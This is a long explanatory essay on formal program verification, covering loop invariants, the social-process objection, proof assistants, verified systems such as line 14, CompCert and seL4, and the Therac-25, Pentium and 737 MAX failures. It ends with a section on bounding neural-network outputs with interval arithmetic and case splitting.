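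Hoare also needed a rule for loops, because most programs repeat steps. To divide 17 by 5, a simple program starts with a remainder of 17 and a quotient of 0. While the remainder is at least 5, the program subtracts 5 from it and adds 1 to the quotient. The remainder and quotient are 17 and 0, then 12 and 1, 7 and 2, and finally 2 and 3. At each stage the remainder plus 5 times the quotient equals 17. Programmers call a statement that stays true on every pass a loop invariant. Hoare proved the general version of this one, which shows that the quotient and remainder are correct once the remainder is smaller than the divisor.

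But if the divisor is 0, the loop runs for ever, and the triple is still true. Floyd had already given a way to prove that a program finishes, which is to find a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease for ever. The remainder is such a quantity if the divisor is not 0.

Hoare hoped that people would one day prove the correctness of a program, its compiler (the software that translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware. Confidence in the program's results would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". But he expected proofs of nontrivial programs to stay rare until much more powerful proof techniques were available.

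### The objection that nobody would read the proofs

Ten years later De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that verification was "bound to fail". They began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate, generalise and use it, which exposes mistakes. This process can be slow. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before Heawood found the flaw.

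They argued that a program proof would get no such attention, because it is long and dull and concerns only one program. They imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof. Nobody would read the proof, so accepting it would be an act of faith. They did not expect this to happen anyway, because they thought a verifier would reject every real program.

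They also objected that people's requirements start out informal, so somebody has to turn them into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step. Specifications for real systems are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Real programs also keep changing, so the proof of one version might not help much with the next. They noted that by 1979 nobody had verified a working system.

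The paper was influential. Funding for program verification fell and students were discouraged from entering the field, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), which gives no figures. Leslie Lamport, who worked on verification, replied in the same journal. In a note on that reply, *Letter to the Editor*, he credits the paper with excellent observations but thinks it compared sensible engineers with only the most naive supporters of verification, of whom there were "unfortunately, quite a few". The argument has not entirely ended. Lipton reported in *a polemical overreach* (2019) that the editor of a collection of classic papers had a colleague who wanted this one left out.

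Proof assistants, programs in which people build a proof while the computer checks every step, answered the objection about readers. In one design, called LCF, only a small core of the program can create theorems, and only by applying the rules of logic. A bug elsewhere may stop a user from finding a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem. In the other common design, the assistant writes out the complete proof so that a small separate program can check it. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) treats these designs as alternatives. Both reduce what people must trust to a piece of code short enough to study.

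Vardi concludes in *Program Verification* that De Millo and colleagues were right that proofs need a social process, but that the process can be confined to this core. Everyone who uses a proof assistant relies on the same core, so it gets the repeated scrutiny that a single program's proof never would. People still have to read the statement the computer has proved, because a checker cannot check whether it is the statement they wanted.

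### What the tools contributed

A proof assistant mainly catches bad proofs, and a person still has to supply the ideas. Tools built on automatic solvers reduced that work. A solver takes a set of logical constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them. To check the triple above, a tool would have the solver search for values with x ≥ 0, y = x + 1 and y ≤ 0. No whole numbers satisfy all three, which proves the triple for whole numbers. For 32-bit integers, the solver returns x = 2,147,483,647, which the programmer can use as a test case.

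Static analysers examine a program without running it and look for a fixed list of faults, such as overflow and division by zero, so nobody has to write a specification. One method is to calculate the range of values each variable can take. If x lies between 0 and 100, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 101 and cannot overflow. The calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones, so the tool may warn of faults that can never happen, but a well-designed analyser does not miss a fault on its list. According to Woodcock et al. (2009), in *Verification & Formal Methods*, an analyser called Astrée proved automatically that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, and did the same for flight-control code on the A380. These proofs rule out certain kinds of crash but do not establish that the aircraft responds correctly to the pilot.

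Researchers developed the first model checkers in the early 1980s. These programs check whether a property holds in every state a finite system can reach. Chip companies such as Intel adopted them in the 1990s because faults in a finished chip are so hard to correct. Model checking proves less than full verification, but it is more automatic and costs less, so companies were willing to buy it. Vardi thinks the early literature on verification missed this commercial lesson.

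### Three systems in figures

Nobody has proved Hoare's whole list, from program to hardware, for a large commercial system. People have proved one layer at a time, and the best-known examples are a train control program, a compiler and the core of an operating system. The train figures come from Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, the compiler figures from Xavier Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), and the operating system figures from *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) by Gerwin Klein and colleagues.

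| | Paris Métro line 14 | CompCert compiler | seL4 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 86,000 lines of Ada | About 6,000 lines | 8,700 lines of C |
| Specification and proof | 115,000 lines in the B language, with 27,800 separate proofs | About 36,000 lines | About 200,000 lines |
| Effort | 7.1 person-months for the proofs that needed a person; total not given | 3 person-years | About 20 person-years, including tools |
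| In service or complete | 1998 | 2008 (first public release) | 2009 |
| Years since Floyd's paper | 31 | 41 | 42 |

The effort figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Floyd's paper is also a late starting point, and counting from Turing's would add 18 years to each interval.

### The driverless trains of line 14

RATP, which runs the Paris Métro, pushed its supplier to use proof on line 14. It had introduced its first train control system with safety-critical software at the end of the 1980s. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that the system behaved unsafely in trials on the track, after engineers had finished validating it with tests. A group of experts, including Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method, used proof without tools to fix the safety faults that the tests had missed. In 1993 RATP began paying to turn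 the B tools into an industrial product, and in 1995 it required the supplier, Matra Transport International, to use the method for line 14.

With B, engineers write the specification first and develop the program from it. Line 14 is divided into blocks of track, and the rule that no two trains may occupy the same block is an invariant. Suppose one operation moves a train into a block, but only if the block is empty. The tool generates a proof obligation, which requires the engineers to prove that if the rule holds and the block is empty, the rule still holds after the train has moved. If they forget the condition, they cannot prove the obligation. The engineers then add detail in stages, with new obligations at each stage, until a tool can translate the result into Ada, an ordinary programming language.

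The tools proved all but 8.1 percent of line 14's obligations automatically. Abrial calculated 7.1 person-months for the rest by assuming that people completed 15 proofs a day. His figure leaves out the specification and design, which can take much longer than the proofs. For the Canarsie line in New York, a larger project that also used B, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014) lists 28 person-months for writing the requirements formally and 9 for interactive proof.

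*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), an account by the company behind the B tools, reports that nobody found a bug in the line 14 software after the proof was complete, either in testing or since the line opened in October 1998. Bonvoisin also reports that the software never needed modification. Both organisations had invested in B, but a serious fault would have been hard to hide for so long on a busy metro line.

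RATP ran its own checks alongside Matra's, using different methods. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that RATP's checks included more than 5,000 tests, led to 400 criticisms of the specifications, and found 110 anomalies in several versions of the safety-critical software. The developers corrected every safety-critical anomaly before releasing the last version. The clean record since 1998 is therefore evidence for proof combined with independent testing. Proof alone could not have resolved the 400 criticisms, because it takes the specification as given.

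The proof also did not cover the whole program. According to Abrial, Matra developed one third of it in B. The engineers also had to assume that the track data were correct, that the sensors reported the trains' positions correctly, and that translating the program into Ada and then into machine instructions did not change its meaning. RATP checked the track data separately and found a great many errors.

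Despite this success, European procurement rules stopped RATP from requiring B, so its tenders asked for B or another method with equivalent proving capacity. The railway standard EN 50128 highly recommended formal methods for the most critical software but still allowed developers to rely on tests. Some suppliers chose methods without proof, so RATP learned to prove properties of their finished software itself. According to Bonvoisin, every time it did so it found unsafe bugs that the earlier validation had missed. This is better evidence for proof than line 14, because the proof and the earlier validation examined the same code. B also spread commercially, and one Alstom train control system built with it runs on more than 100 metros.

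### CompCert, and an attempt to break it

A proof about a program's source code is of little use if the compiler translates the program wrongly. Leroy, at the French research institute Inria, started work on CompCert in 2005 to remove that risk. CompCert translates most of the C language into the instructions of particular processors. Leroy wrote it in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq, and proved that the translated program behaves only in ways that the original allows. The theorem covers every valid C program, so users do not need a new proof for each program they compile. John McCarthy and James Painter had already proved a compiler for simple arithmetic expressions correct in 1967, the year of Floyd's paper.

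Leroy's proof depended on several things he had not proved. His mathematical definitions of C and the processor's instructions had to be accurate. Early versions of the compiler also relied on an unproved front end, which reads the C text and simplifies it, and on the assembler and linker that produce the final file. Users also had to trust Coq and the software that turned Leroy's Coq text into a program they could run.

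For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If two versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently compiled others incorrectly.

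CompCert's errors were all in code the proof did not cover or in the proof's assumptions. Six were wrong translations by the unproved front end, and Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of it. In another case, CompCert produced instructions containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, which the assembler happened to catch. The definition of the processor had left out that limit, so the proof was valid only for a processor without it. This is the same mistake as in the triple about x + 1, even though an expert had spent years proving the compiler correct.

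The researchers found no wrong translations in the proved middle stages of CompCert after about six years of processor time. GCC and LLVM are far larger and do more, so raw bug counts are not a fair comparison. But the researchers had found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, and the proof is the obvious explanation for the difference. Industrial use in critical equipment took longer. By 2018, about 50 years after the first compiler proof, the engine maker MTU was using CompCert for software that controls emergency generators at nuclear power plants.

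### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a fault in it can compromise every program running on it. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, designed the seL4 kernel to be small enough to prove correct. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a more detailed specification, and the C code. They then used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows. The proof rules out many common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

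Testing had found 16 faults in the C code before the proof was complete, and the proof revealed another 144. The proof took a lot of work, with about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Of the 20 person-years, 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a similar new kernel would take about 6 person-years.

The abstract specification was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code. Anyone who wants to know what the team proved about seL4 has to understand those lines, so part of the 1979 objection still applies. The team also had to assume that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly language, the start-up code and the handling of the processor's fast memory were correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues removed the need to assume the compiler was correct by proving that the machine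 code for one type of processor matched the C.

In 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that steal data by exploiting the shortcuts processors take to run faster. Vardi considers them evidence of a large gap between a processor's documented behaviour and its internal workings, which he sees as a major barrier to full verification. The seL4 proof used a processor model without those shortcuts, and seL4's developers had to add a defence against Meltdown on Intel processors.

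In February 2017 a Boeing helicopter using the seL4 kernel completed an autonomous flight while attackers tried to disrupt the flight from one of the helicopter's own computers. A safety pilot was on board but did not touch the controls. DARPA, the successor to the agency that had supported Floyd 50 years earlier, paid for the project.

### Why most software was never proved

Industry still makes little use of formal methods outside safety and security, according to Jonathan Bowen. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes considerable disagreement about whether machine-checked proof is practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. Even Hoare partly gave up his 1969 vision. Vardi quotes him as writing in 1995 that the world "just does not suffer significantly" from the problems the research was meant to solve.

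Cost is one reason. At seL4's rate of about 435 lines of code per person-year, proving a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to size. An experienced team would be faster, and AI can now write many proofs. The benefit also depends on how serious a failure would be, and Vardi contrasts an operating system's kernel with a dating app. For railway signalling, *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a European study that projected benefits of about five times the cost. A company whose customers put up with bugs and install updates has much less reason to pay for proofs. Public bodies funded or demanded the work on all three of the systems above.

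Changing requirements are another reason. The seL4 team added one feature that affected less than 5 percent of the code, and proving the kernel again took about 17 percent of the original effort. De Millo and colleagues had expected something like this. RATP, by contrast, found that proving a supplier's finished software cost about as much as ordinary validation the first time but much less for later versions, because the tools could repeat most of the work. This may be because RATP checked selected safety properties of software that does much the same job on every metro line, while the seL4 team proved the full behaviour of a kernel whose parts all interact.

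Missing specifications are the hardest of these problems to solve with better tools. A metro has rules that engineers can write down, such as keeping two trains out of one block. The rules for most software are less clear, and those for neural networks that recognise objects are less clear still. Abrial found that industrial requirements documents are usually either almost nonexistent or far too wordy. One very large document for an aircraft alarm system left out the requirement that the system should not give false alarms, because the people who wrote it thought everybody knew that. A proof assistant could therefore have confirmed that a program met the written requirements even if it sounded the alarm throughout every flight.

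## Three software failures and what commercial pressure did before and after them

As a large customer, RATP could insist on proof. But most people whose lives depend on software do not buy it themselves, so the maker's commercial interests largely decide how much safety work gets done. Those interests affected safety work differently in three well-documented failures involving a radiation machine, a processor and an airliner.

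### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had the commercial version ready in late 1982, and hospitals installed 11 machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, three of them fatal. No authority officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, based on lawsuits and regulators' files.

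The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours, it sent electrons straight into the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, the electrons hit a target, producing X-rays that passed through a filter. The filter absorbed so much that this mode needed about 100 times the beam current. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The main hazard was an electron beam at the current used for X-rays with no target or filter in its path.

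On the previous model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. AECL decided not to duplicate them all on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly from routines for older machines. Leveson and Turner saw other companies increasingly making the same choice, because they thought hardware backups were not worth the expense or trusted software more than hardware.

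AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It nevertheless assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy", with no justification.

### The eight-second error

A race condition caused the overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. This is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous activities happen to finish.

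1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, filled in the other fields and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. A set-up routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the command line.
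4. The set-up routine was meant to check for such edits while it waited. A programming mistake switched the check off after the first of several short waits, so the routine kept the X-ray settings.
5. A separate routine read the new mode and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The set-up routine finished, found data entry marked as complete and allowed treatment to start.

In March 1986 the screen showed electron mode and "beam ready", but a patient who should have received 180 rads received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The beam overwhelmed the detectors, so the display showed far too low a dose. It also showed the message "Malfunction 54", but the operator was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

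A different error caused the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a one-byte variable to record whether it still had to check the turntable, and any value except 0 meant "check". It added 1 to the variable on every pass through a set-up routine. One byte can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable went back to 0 and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" when the variable was at 0. This is the same kind of overflow that makes Hoare's triple about x + 1 false on a real machine.

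A physicist at the University of Chicago later found the Tyler error in the Therac-20 too. When new students there edited the settings in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses, up to three times a week. Its protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. The same error killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits. This is strong evidence that the hardware, not the quality of the code, had been protecting patients.

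### How AECL answered reports of injury

After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the fault, but it changed the switch mechanism and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude".

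Relying on that number also caused harm. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose partly because of it. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them in a letter that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Tyler's physicist, Fritz Hager, says the company told him the same a month later. Tyler put its machine back into use on April 7, 1986, and four days later it overdosed a second patient, who died within three weeks.

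Hager then worked with the operator until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will by typing fast, as an experienced operator would. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that speed was necessary. As a first remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger.

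The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, but AECL did not settle on a plan for correcting it until July 1987, after five revisions. The second Yakima overdose happened during this delay. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after Tyler, which the company had not yet installed, would have prevented it. The final plan included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and an independent sensor on the turntable.

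Canada's radiation regulator had asked for much of this in November 1985, before four of the six overdoses had come to light and before anyone had died of one. It wanted the machine to stop completely after a dose-rate fault and an independent check on the turntable. AECL reduced the permitted restarts from five to three and did not install the check. The regulator had found a suitable remedy without knowing about the race condition, but it did not enforce its request in time.

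### Thirteen years to an enforced rule

The FDA had not approved the Therac-25 before AECL sold it. Under a 1976 law, a maker could put many new devices on the market by notifying the agency and showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing product. AECL took this route with the Therac-25, although it had removed the protection that made the machine's predecessor safe. FDA rules of 1984 required manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries, but hospitals had no such duty. A later government study found that the agency knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals.

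Congress closed part of this gap in November 1990 with the Safe Medical Devices Act. According to the FDA's *A History of Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States*, the act made hospitals report and let the agency order recalls. It also let the FDA regulate how companies design devices. The agency issued guidance on reviewing computer-controlled devices in 1991 and published its design rules in October 1996. The rules took effect in June 1997, and the FDA began to enforce the design requirements in June 1998, 13 years after the first overdose.

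The Therac-25 was one of many reasons for the rules. FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) cites the agency's own recall data. Design errors caused about 44 percent of the quality problems behind recalls from late 1983 to 1989. They caused over 90 percent of software failures, and the usual error was failing to validate the software before routine production. New rules replaced these in February 2026, mainly by adopting the international standard ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar to the old rules.

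None of this made hardware interlocks universal. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson reports that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Five missing entries and $475 million

The Pentium error injured nobody. Intel released the processor in 1993 with a new method of division that worked out two binary digits at a time, twice as many as the previous chip. The circuit looked up each pair of digits in a table.

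The method can correct small mistakes because it allows negative digits. Suppose a similar procedure in ordinary decimals divides 87 by 3 and wrongly picks 3 as the first digit. Subtracting 30 × 3 leaves −3, so the next digit is −1, and the answer is 30 − 1 = 29. But if the procedure picks 0 as the first digit, the last digit must account for all 87. Even a 9 accounts for only 27, so the procedure cannot correct the mistake.

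The Pentium's flaw was the second kind of mistake. The chip's table had 2,048 entries, and the designers filled the ones they thought the circuit would never use with 0. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which examined the chip's transistors under a microscope, found that the designers had drawn the boundary of the unused region in the wrong place. As a result, 16 entries that should have held 2 held 0, and the circuit could reach five of them. Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries. A designer of the next processor recalled that engineers had relied on a faulty proof that they could shrink the table, but the 2024 analysis rejects this account because the previous chip had no such table.

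Intel's Pentium chip gave a wrong answer to about one random division in nine billion, usually in the ninth or tenth digit. Intel's own testers found the error in May 1994, and the company corrected later chips without announcing the error. In October the mathematician Thomas Nicely found it independently, and he emailed magazines and colleagues after Intel's support line dismissed his report. Intel offered replacements only to customers who could convince its engineers that they needed the accuracy, which infuriated other customers.

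Intel calculated that a typical user would meet the Pentium's division error once in 27,000 years, which implies about 900 divisions a day. IBM, which had a competing processor, said the error could happen every few days, and on December 12 it stopped shipping computers with the Pentium. About a week later Intel offered to replace every faulty chip. In January 1995 Intel announced a charge of $475 million, according to *The Pentium FDIV bug and recall*.

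The 2024 analysis largely supports Intel's assessment of the risk, since Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the error in real use. But anyone could type in his example and get the same wrong answer every time. A Pentium engineer thought this was why the outcry grew so large. Intel could not correct chips it had already sold because their internal instructions were fixed in the hardware.

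### Intel replaces tests with proof

According to McLellan's *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (2019), Intel's managers responded to the error with "don't ever let this happen again", and in 1996 the company began proving properties of the Pentium's floating-point unit, which does this kind of arithmetic. McLellan was writing on the blog of Cadence, which sells verification tools, so his account of the motive is not disinterested. But the timing fits his account, and the error had cost Intel $475 million, which gave the company reason to look for a better method.

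Intel later used proof routinely for arithmetic circuits, usually to supplement testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how proof became the main method of checking the Core i7 processor's execution cluster, the part of the chip that carries out all its basic operations. The team "dropped coverage driven testing entirely" for the cluster, so engineers no longer kept adding tests until they had exercised enough of the design. The paper was published 15 years after the Pentium error.

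They used symbolic simulation, which feeds a circuit letters, such as *a* and *b*, instead of the particular values, such as 1 and 0, used in an ordinary simulation. It produces a formula for the output, which a computer can compare with the formula the designers wanted. A single run can therefore cover every combination of inputs.

Intel had two advantages that most software companies lack. Its engineers had an exact specification, because a standard published in 1985 defines the correct result of a division to the last digit. The payroll of the French railways and a network that recognises doorways have no such specification. Intel also sold millions of copies of each design, so the cost of a proof per chip was very small. Market pressure sped up the mathematical work, but the problem was already suited to mathematics.

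### The 737 MAX: a mature discipline under pressure

Detailed rules for aviation software had existed for two decades when Boeing designed the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Airbus had launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its single-aisle airliner, in December 2010. Boeing was considering a completely new aircraft, but in July 2011 American Airlines placed a large order with Airbus, and within weeks Boeing committed to updating the 737 instead. The US House transportation committee concluded in a September 2020 report that the rivalry had put the programme under great financial pressure. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new one without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if regulators required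 it.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Indonesian flight, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS did what its specification required, pushing the nose down again and again until the pilots lost control.

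The flaw was in the hazard assessment. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that kill no one. Indonesia's investigators explained that a higher rating would have required a more rigorous failure analysis. Assurance levels also depend on these ratings, so a mistake at this stage weakens later checks.

The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and reacting within about four seconds. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had never simulated a faulty sensor with all the other cockpit alarms it would set off. During development, Boeing had also roughly quadrupled the function's largest single movement of the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

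The FAA had to certify the aircraft, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as one complete function, and that the FAA did not know enough about it to judge it independently. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents who did this work said they perceived undue pressure.

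In its case for MCAS, Boeing also argued that the function's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). However, the tanker's version compared two sensors. AECL had likewise reused code from a machine whose interlocks hid the code's errors.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash happened before the correction was finished. The corrected version compares both sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work.

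### What made the pressure help or harm

| | Therac-25 | Pentium | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Patients; AECL settled lawsuits | Intel: $475 million | Passengers and crews; later Boeing, which estimated more than $18 billion in January 2020 |
| Could outsiders see and trace the failure? | Only after a physicist learned to reproduce it | Yes, on any affected computer | Yes, but only from crash investigations |
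| Approval before sale | Notification of similarity to an existing product | None | Full certification |
| Independent check by a regulator | Little before the accidents | None | Weakened by delegation and scattered documents |

The Pentium had no regulator and got the fastest remedy, about two months after Nicely noticed the error. It was the least dangerous of the three products, so the commercial pressure came more from embarrassment and lost sales than from harm. Customers could demonstrate the Pentium's fault themselves, but the hospitals using the Therac-25 could not, and AECL's assurances kept them from learning about one another's patients. Leveson and Turner argue that manufacturers have more incentive to satisfy customers than to satisfy government agencies, and they credit users with forcing AECL to act. But the users succeeded only after they had met and compared what they knew.

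The risk of a large financial loss is not enough to prevent failures either. The crashes cost Boeing about 40 times what the Pentium error cost Intel, yet the prospect of such a loss did not prevent them. A late aircraft would certainly have lost orders to Airbus, while a crash seemed unlikely and years away. Approval before sale is partly meant to correct this imbalance by making a company pay for safety work before it earns anything, but this works only if the regulator understands the product well enough to refuse it.

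Three famous cases suggest that commercial pressure speeds up safety work when failures are easy to reproduce and quickly cost the maker money, and slows it when the harm falls on others or comes much later. They cannot show how often each effect occurs.

### Lessons for AI, and a claim about testing

Kroll and colleagues list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. The researchers find these habits in AI companies that treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, and in "human in the loop" arrangements that make a nurse responsible for a chatbot's bad advice.

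One of its examples is a program that chose patients for extra medical care. The developers were concerned about bias, but they used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Less has been spent on Black patients in the United States than on other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. No patient could have discovered this from a single decision, the way Nicely discovered the error in Intel's chip from a single division, so the mechanism that worked so well on Intel would have been weak here.

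The paper is less careful about some of its history. It says "complete testing" would have revealed the Pentium error. If this means trying every input, the claim is true, but the test would be impossible to finish. Two numbers in the common 64-bit format each have 52 binary digits after the leading one, which makes 2¹⁰⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10³¹. At a billion divisions a second, testing them all would take more than 600 trillion years. If "complete testing" means testing every table entry the designers thought the circuit could reach, the claim is false, because they had wrongly classed the five bad entries as unreachable.

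More testing could have found the Pentium's division error sooner. At a million random divisions a second, a tester with a finished chip would have met the error about once every two and a half hours, and could have detected it by comparing the answers with those from an older processor. Intel's testers did find it, but only after the Pentium was on sale. More testing could not have shown that no other errors remained, and Intel later used proof for that purpose.

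Kroll and colleagues, citing Leveson and Turner, also attribute the neglect of the Therac-25 accidents partly to poor risk assessment by "operators and regulators". Leveson and Turner place much more of the responsibility on AECL, which told hospitals that overdoses were impossible and did not carry out the Canadian regulator's request.

The paper's most useful example may be a limit the industry imposed on itself. Large internet companies set an "error budget", which limits how much downtime a service may have. When a service exceeds it, engineers can hold back new features, and managers who overrule them have to justify it afterwards. This works because the company loses money when its service is down. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

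## Proving properties of neural networks

Intel could prove its arithmetic circuits correct because a standard defines the right answer to every division. A trained neural network also does arithmetic. Its parameters are fixed, and it only multiplies, adds and applies a few simple functions. Engineers can therefore prove one kind of statement about it, that its output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated region.

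### A network with two neurons

Most of these proofs concern networks built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron is active when its ReLU receives a positive number. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Of the ways to find an upper bound on y, interval arithmetic takes the least computation. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the output of the first neuron lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for the second neuron, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct, but y never gets near 4. To reach it, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second, and interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons receive the same x₂.

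Splitting the problem by which neurons are active gives the exact answer, because in each case the network reduces to a simple linear formula.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 |
| positive | zero or negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| zero or negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, and it equals 2 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

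Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper, because each layer starts from the loose intervals of the layer before. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced a more precise method with interval arithmetic in parts of some small networks. The bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in one with six.

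### Why the cases multiply

Two neurons give four cases, and each further neuron can double the number. A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists.

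The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means choosing true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 when this clause is true and 0 when it is false. A network's inputs could also be fractions, but a second output can rule these out. It uses the formula x − ReLU(2x − 1), which, for x between 0 and 1, gives 0 only if x is 0 or 1. A tool that quickly verified every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

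NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many useful problems are easier. Branch-and-bound tools take advantage of this by calculating bounds for the whole region first and splitting it only where the bounds are too loose. They usually replace intervals with straight lines, a method known as CROWN since 2018. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than z/2 + 1. Using this line for both neurons in the example gives

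y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do in interval arithmetic. An engineer who only needed to know that y stays below 3.5 could stop here.

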